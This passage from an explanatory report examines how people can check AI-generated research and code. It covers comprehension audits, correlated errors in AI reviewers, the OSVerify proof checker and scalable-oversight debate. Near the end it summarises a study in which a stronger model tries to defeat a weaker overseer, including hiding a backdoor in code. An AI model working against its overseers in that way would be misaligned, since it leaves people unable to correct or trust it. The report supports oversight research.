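An author can explain a change only if they understand it. In the same survey, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI, and 26% said less often. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Adding AI reviewers doesn't help here, because there may still be no person who knows what the code does.

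They propose *comprehension audits*, which test people's understanding of the work rather than the work itself. The audits are for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where a fault in AI-written research code can end up in the next model. They would work like this:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as few human comments.
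2. The auditors study the code, the results and the records, and prepare questions.
3. They call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. These people may use AI tools to find and show their work but not to answer the questions.
4. At least one person has to be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process in depth. The group also needs a good knowledge of the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already understands.
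5. If the group fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the group can show that it understands it.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of projects would fail.

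No company has tried these audits, and the grading rules need practical testing, according to the proposal. Auditors would also need to be about as expert as the people they question. A team can understand its work well and still be wrong, so the audits would add to a review of the results rather than replace it.

### What a second AI reviewer adds

Adding a second AI reviewer is easier than finding more experts, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a search produces 10,000 wrong candidates, and each of two checkers passes 1% of wrong candidates when tested alone:

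| How the second checker's errors relate to the first's | Wrong candidates that pass both | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.01% |
| It misses half of what the first misses | 50 | 0.5% |
| It misses everything the first misses | 100 | 1% |

If nine correct candidates also pass both checkers, 90% of the results that reach people are correct in the first row, but only 15% are in the second. The second checker's own error rate is the same in every row, so a team can't use it to tell which row applies. To find out, the team can save the false passes that people discover and run the second checker on them.

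Extra reviewers can also reject more good work. If ten reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of correct candidates, their errors are independent, and one rejection is enough to fail a candidate, about 40% of correct candidates will fail. A strict AI checker described in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected all ten invalid proofs in a test, but also three of the eleven valid ones. Because the test included only ten invalid proofs, the true share of invalid proofs that the checker passes could still be as high as 26%.

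Having the same model check a proof repeatedly helps only up to a point. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each proof up to 64 times and found that the benefit of extra votes levelled off. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't help it detect an error that it usually misses.

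Models from different companies can miss the same error too. Liu reports that twelve rounds of AI review, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, found nothing wrong in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years, but the draft contained an error. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 cases, so the error was probably hard for all of these models to find. OSVerify, the AI reviewer that Nie and colleagues built, then found the error using an older model. Liu helped write both the proof and OSVerify, and one case chosen by the tool's developers is weak evidence of how often this happens.

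### How OSVerify separates finding errors from judging them

OSVerify gives the search for possible errors to one AI agent, the proposer, and the decision about each of them to another, the validator. It reviews a proof in four steps:

1. It splits the proof into two parts and each part into two again. With the whole proof, this makes up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. The proposer examines each piece, with the full proof still available, and lists anything that might be wrong.
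3. The validator takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is unfounded, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main experiments, it repeated each decision 16 times.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error received. If the score reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

If the proposer suspected two errors in each of seven pieces, the validator would make 224 judgements on a single proof. This is worthwhile only if judging one suspected error is much easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this on proofs from First Proof, using a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of good from bad. The same model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on single suspected errors. But the validator can't confirm an error that the proposer doesn't suspect.

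The researchers then compared OSVerify with a simple vote of 16 judgements. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of right proofs, and they used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that still passed:

| Method | Putnam (student competition) | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | First Proof (research problems) |
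|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgements | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |

On the research problems, even the best version passed more than a third of the wrong proofs. If one proof in ten is right, an expert would have to read about 4.6 of the proofs that pass to find a right one, compared with 7.1 after a simple vote. This saves work, but experts still have to read every proof that passes. The saving could be smaller in practice, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. The First Proof set also had only 35 right proofs.

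With stronger models, OSVerify has reviewed real papers, including the eleven OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier. The developers say that human experts confirmed the mistakes it found and that every paper's main conclusion still held after corrections. A reviewer that rejected any paper with a real mistake would therefore have rejected all eleven preprints. For work like this, a list of errors is more useful to people than a verdict. Liu estimates that a check runs for one to five hours. Working out how much expert time it saves would also require knowing how many false alarms the experts had to read.

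### Results that people reject for other reasons

A reviewer can point to the step where a proof fails, but it is harder to say in advance what would make a research project acceptable. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

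Two cases give almost no information about how often agents fail, since two rejections in a row are compatible with any acceptance rate up to about 78%. But they show that an agent can complete all the engineering without producing a result that people who know the question will accept. Checking only whether the experiments had run would not have predicted the authors' verdicts.

Outsiders often lack what they need to check such work. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step logs needed to repeat a run. Without those seeds or logs, a reviewer has to guess which of many possible runs led to the published claim.

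### Debate and weaker overseers

If AI systems become better than people at a task, people will have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. One proposed solution is *debate*, in which two strong AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the other side has a reason to point it out. Debate works only if the judge can recognise a real flaw once it is pointed out, and if a persuasive debater can't win with an invented one.

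OSVerify's results give some support to the first condition, since its model was much better at judging a suspected error than at judging a whole proof. They provide less evidence about the second, because the proposer was not trying to mislead the validator.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% on average. They also considered oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they calculated these success rates:

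| Contest | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. They apply to a model that works against its overseer, so they are not error rates for honest mistakes. But even in debate, the stronger model would prevail over its overseer almost half the time. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of an AI company using such methods in production.

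An exact checker such as Lean's kernel avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to match the ability of the system it checks.

### Whether checking stays easier than producing

Some people expect human review to shrink to setting goals and reading samples. They reason that checking a result is usually easier than producing it, which is the idea behind Wei's verifier's law. A few companies already work this way. One of them, StrongDM, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," in instructions quoted by Newman and colleagues.

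Others expect checking to become the harder part. Liu writes that verification "has become the expensive step" in mathematics. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before its content becomes too hard for experts to understand.

Part of this disagreement comes from comparing review with different things. If a programmer takes five hours to write a change and a colleague takes half an hour to review it, review is 9% of the work. If an AI agent cuts the programmer's part to 15 minutes, review becomes 67% of the work, although it is no harder than before. If the programmer uses the saved time to make more changes, the colleague will soon have no time for anything but review. Reviewing a change is still easier than writing it by hand, but it now takes more human time than getting an agent to write it.

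The main dispute is whether the half hour of review is still necessary. A formal proof doesn't need it once people have checked the statement. In ordinary code and prose proofs, people still find serious problems in a large share of what automatic checks pass, as METR's maintainers and the mathematicians who graded Aletheia's answers did. But much of that evidence involves models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

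The fall in human review per change at companies could mean that people have good reason to trust the AI reviewers, or only that they have run out of time. A company could test whether its AI reviewers can be trusted by having people fully review a random sample of the changes they have approved. If 300 such reviews found no serious fault, the rate of serious faults that people can find would be below 1%. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the rate was falling. The company studies don't show this, because they observed ordinary work, in which nobody assigned changes to human review at random.

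In such a test, people should review the changes before they see the AI's comments. Otherwise, they may look mainly where the AI looked and miss the same faults. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Without such tests, there is a strong case for reviewing only goals and samples where an exact checker covers what people want. The case is weak for prose proofs, most new software and open-ended research. In those areas, the company figures show that people review less per change, but they don't show that this is safe.

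### What people should review

**Harder tasks** need more review because a larger share of the candidates that pass are wrong.

**Longer results** have more room for errors. If each page of a prose proof has a 1% chance of containing a serious error that AI reviewers miss, a 10-page proof has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-page proof has about a 63% chance. Length matters much less for a formal proof, because the kernel checks every line.

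Weaker checkers leave more errors for people to find. A second checker makes up for this only if it catches errors the first one misses.

People need a lower error rate when the stakes are higher. A team using AI to search for faster code might review only a sample of the changes, but it may need to read every change to the code that handles payments.

| Domain | What people should review | What calls for more review |
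|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules, the scoring and the test conditions | Opponents who may search for weaknesses |
| Mathematical objects | The scoring program, and whether each new record is really new | Rounded numbers, or a surprisingly large improvement |
| Formal proofs | The statement and the definitions it uses | New definitions, or a surprisingly easy proof |
| Prose proofs | Every proof that others will rely on, after AI reviewers have removed some of the wrong ones | Long proofs, or a hard step with few details |
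| Code that must behave like an older version | The tests, and a random sample of the changes | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| New software features | The purpose and design of each change, and all code where a fault could do serious harm | Large changes, or authors who can't explain them |
| Open-ended research | The question, the method and the conclusion of each project | Missing logs, or results that will shape the next AI model |
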